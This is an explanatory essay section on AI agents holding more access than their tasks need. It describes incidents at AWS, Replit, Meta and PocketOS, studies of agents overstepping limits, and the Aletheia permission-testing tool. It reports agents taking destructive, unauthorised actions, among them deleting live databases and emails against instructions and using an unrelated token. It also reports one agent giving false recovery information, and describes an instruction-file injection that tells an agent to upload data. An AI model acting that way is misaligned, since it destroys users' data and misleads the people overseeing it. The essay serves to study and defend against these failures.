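A team can compare the decisions of the old and new rules on a record of past commands, much as it would compare versions of a central policy. The comparison reflects what the agents will do only if it includes each developer's saved approvals as well as the shared file.

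## Agents with more access than their task needed

A permission rule decides whether a tool call runs. The login, role or token behind the call determines what it can do once it runs. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent's credentials should allow only what its task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes this as rarely achieved in practice. It is especially hard to achieve with agents because they choose their own steps, so nobody knows beforehand exactly which permissions a task will use.

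### Kiro and the AWS cost service

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, stopped working in one region. Two months later, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Four unnamed people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make the changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them. Such changes normally required a second person's approval, but the engineers involved hadn't needed it.

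Amazon published a reply the next day. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. The fault was in a role, a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries.

The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In its reply, Amazon doesn't dispute that Kiro made the changes, nor does it dispute the deletion or the 13 hours. Both sides agree that the permissions were too broad. This supports Amazon's claim that the role made the damage possible, since no tool can delete an environment under a role that doesn't permit it.

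It doesn't support Amazon's further claim to the newspaper that AI's involvement was a coincidence. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment, but might not have chosen to. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no error rates. The newspaper's sources can't settle that question either, because they only describe a sequence of events. The internal review that could confirm that sequence isn't public.

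The configuration error was a role that could delete a live environment without a second person's approval. The agent's mistake, if the sources are right, was to choose deletion as a repair. A role that could change the environment but not delete it would have prevented the deletion. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, so somebody presumably either approved the deletion or had relaxed the default, though neither account says which. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which adds a second person but doesn't necessarily narrow the role.

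### Limits that existed only in words

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, whose product builds software from plain-language requests, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody may change the software. SaaStr reports that he repeated the instruction many times, including eleven times in capital letters, and that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The agent deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't recover them, but he later did.

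The agent made mistakes by running destructive commands during the freeze and giving false information about recovery, but the configuration error was Replit's. Development and live data shared a single database, so an agent that needed to experiment on development data could also destroy live data. Lemkin hadn't known this. Fortune (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, saying that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this "should never be possible". Masad had reason to play down a fault in his own product, so his admission is good evidence. The agent's explanation that it had panicked is much weaker evidence, because a model can write a plausible reason for an action without that reason having caused it.

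Read-only access to the live data would have prevented the deletion however the agent interpreted the freeze. Replit's agent now can't modify the live database and reads a copy of it instead. The agent can still affect live data indirectly, because changes to the structure of the development database carry over when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but if the user doesn't confirm that a column was renamed, publishing deletes the data in it.

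An instruction failed in a similar way in February 2026. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the personal assistant OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails anyway. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), which quotes her posts about it, suggests that the instruction was lost when the software condensed a very large inbox to fit the model's working memory. The agent had worked properly for weeks on a smaller test inbox. The task only required reading mail, so a login that could not delete it would have been enough.

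### A token for domain names

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted it. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

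1. The agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when a credential didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.
3. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove domain names.
4. It sent Railway a `volumeDelete` request with the token. Railway deleted the live volume at once, without asking for confirmation.

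About 30 hours later, Crane wrote that the backups were gone too and that the newest usable copy was three months old. But Railway recovered all the data, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps separate backups offsite, and the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery.

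Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", with an administrator's full powers, and that customers can't restrict tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available. But he conceded that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. This resembles the administrator-by-default smell in infrastructure code.

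Railway's *Public API* describes the token types. The last two columns below are inferences that assume that the domain names belonged to the live system and that PocketOS kept everything in one workspace.

| Token | Covers | Manage the live domains? | Delete the live database? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can reach | Yes | Yes |
| Workspace | One workspace | Yes | Yes |
| Project, for staging | One environment | No | No |
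| Project, for production | One environment | Probably | Probably |

If this is right, Crane was wrong about environments but right about operations. A narrower token would have kept the agent out of PocketOS's other projects, but any of these tokens that could manage the live domains could probably also delete the live database. PocketOS needed a token for domain changes only. Railway also offers access through a login screen where the user approves specific permissions, and its documentation recommends this method for outside applications.

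PocketOS could also have limited the agent's access. A sandbox that hid files outside the task would have kept the token out of reach, and a staging-only token would have given the agent enough access for its work. The agent erred by using a credential nobody had given it for this task and, according to its later explanation, by assuming that the deletion would affect only staging. Railway has since made every deletion through its API reversible for 48 hours, as deletions on its website already were. This limits the damage from a bad request but doesn't narrow anyone's access.

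### Incidents that never become public

These cases can't show how often agents misuse excess access. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving agents, of which 72 caused real-world harm and 89 were demonstrations by researchers. Its labellers attributed 27 of the 199 (14%) to "unchecked authority", meaning that an agent took a high-impact action for which a human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope. In one such case, coding agents pushed internal screenshots to public repositories under employees' accounts. The catalogue covers only published incidents, so the share among all incidents may be different.

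*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters an incident has to pass before it enters a public database. Somebody has to recognise that AI caused the harm, the information has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's scope. Conspicuous failures are over-represented, as they are in counts of repairs to infrastructure code, and the biases at each stage multiply. If a dramatic deletion has a 90% chance of passing each filter and a quiet incident has a 50% chance, about 66% of such deletions become public, compared with about 6% of such quiet incidents.

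Misuse of access that causes no harm mostly goes unrecorded. In an anonymised case from *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), three developers had turned off approval prompts on machines that also held credentials for live databases. Two of their agents deleted tables from live systems. The company didn't record a security incident because the tables were temporary and the developers had intended to rebuild them. But none of its controls would have distinguished a temporary table from a critical one.

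The people who explain an incident often have something at stake. Amazon sells Kiro, and Railway sells hosting to people who use agents. Crane, who had contacted lawyers, blamed two suppliers while his customers were without their bookings. So their admissions against their own interests are stronger evidence than their accounts of each other's faults. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that general collections of AI incidents don't consistently record details such as an agent's credentials and tool access, so readers can't always use them to check these accounts.

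*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports a controlled test of whether agents stay within limits that a user states in words but nothing enforces. According to SmarterArticles, agents took at least one unauthorised action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and harness. Agents that completed more tasks didn't overstep any less. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to more overstepping (23.5%) than planted malicious instructions did (17.6%), so filtering out attacks would leave much of the problem. The tasks came from situations already known to lead agents to overstep, so the everyday rate could be much lower.

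Agents also choose broad tools when narrow ones would do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents did this more than 30% of the time. *OverAct* (2026) found that agents took substantially fewer excess actions, with no drop in task completion, when they were given an exact list of the tools a request needed. Researchers running a benchmark know that list in advance, but a company would have to work it out.

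### Removing one permission at a time

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds unnecessary permissions by experiment, using a method it calls permission-minimality testing. The tool checks instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which an attacker can alter to make a coding agent read credentials or upload files. In the paper's example, a developer asks an agent to rename the function `calculateTotal` to `calculate_total`, but the project's instruction file tells the agent to first upload an archive to an outside machine.

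1. A language model translates the upload instruction into three permissions: read the archive, run the transfer program, and connect to the outside machine.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox with all three permissions. Tests confirm that the renamed function works.
3. Aletheia restores the original project, removes the connection permission and runs the task again. The agent still sees the instruction to upload, but the sandbox blocks the connection.
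4. The renamed function passes the same tests, so the task didn't need the connection, and Aletheia flags the file as suspicious.
5. Aletheia puts the connection permission back and tests the other two in the same way.

With *n* permissions this takes *n* + 1 runs, or four here. Let *C* be the full set of permissions and *C*₋ₚ the set without permission *p*. Let *Y* and *Y*₋ₚ be the agent's finished work under each, and let *A* give the operations that a set actually allows. Then *p* is unnecessary for the task when

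pass(*Y*) ∧ pass(*Y*₋ₚ) ∧ *A*(*C*₋ₚ) ⊊ *A*(*C*)

The last condition requires that removing the permission actually reduces the agent's access. If the agent also has permission to read the whole folder, removing its permission to read the archive changes nothing, and passing the tests would be meaningless. Someone other than whoever wrote the instruction file must also supply the tests, because the writer could otherwise define success to include the upload.

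Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files in the evaluation and 3 of 85 harmless ones (3.5%). Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. However, Shi and colleagues used the same renaming task for every file and tested only one model, GPT-5.5. Almost any attack needs access that renaming a function doesn't, so the perfect detection rate is less surprising than it looks. An attack that used only the access the task does need, like the back door that formal monitors miss, would probably go undetected. The false alarm rate is also hard to interpret, because a file that requests no permissions can't raise a false alarm, and Shi and colleagues don't report how many permissions the harmless files requested.

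A company could apply the same method to an agent's role or token, though Shi and colleagues didn't test this. The test would have exposed the excess access in PocketOS's token, because adding a domain name would still work without permission to delete volumes. The test would have to run on a copy of the system, and the provider would have to let the company remove permission for one operation at a time.

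An agent that completes one task without a permission may still need it for others. Suppose a maintenance agent needs to restore a backup in 2% of its tasks. If the company picks one task at random and removes that permission, the agent has a 98% chance of completing the task anyway. In general, if a share *q* of tasks needs the permission, the chance that the agent completes *m* randomly chosen tasks without it is (1 − *q*)^*m*. With *q* at 2%, the agent would complete all of fifty tasks 36% of the time, and the company would have to test 149 to bring that below 5%. Even then, the permission might matter most in an emergency that the sample didn't include.

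Testing permissions one at a time also doesn't show which ones can be removed together. An agent with two editing tools can finish the task if either one is removed, but perhaps not if both are. A failed run doesn't prove that the removed permission was necessary, because the agent might have planned poorly or run out of time anyway.

A company can therefore use a pass as a reason to remove a permission from everyday use, while keeping a way to grant it again. The maintenance agent could work without permission to restore backups and receive it for a single task when a backup is needed. A person or a rule then has to decide when to grant it. If a person decides, the request becomes another approval prompt, so it should name the backup and the database it will overwrite.
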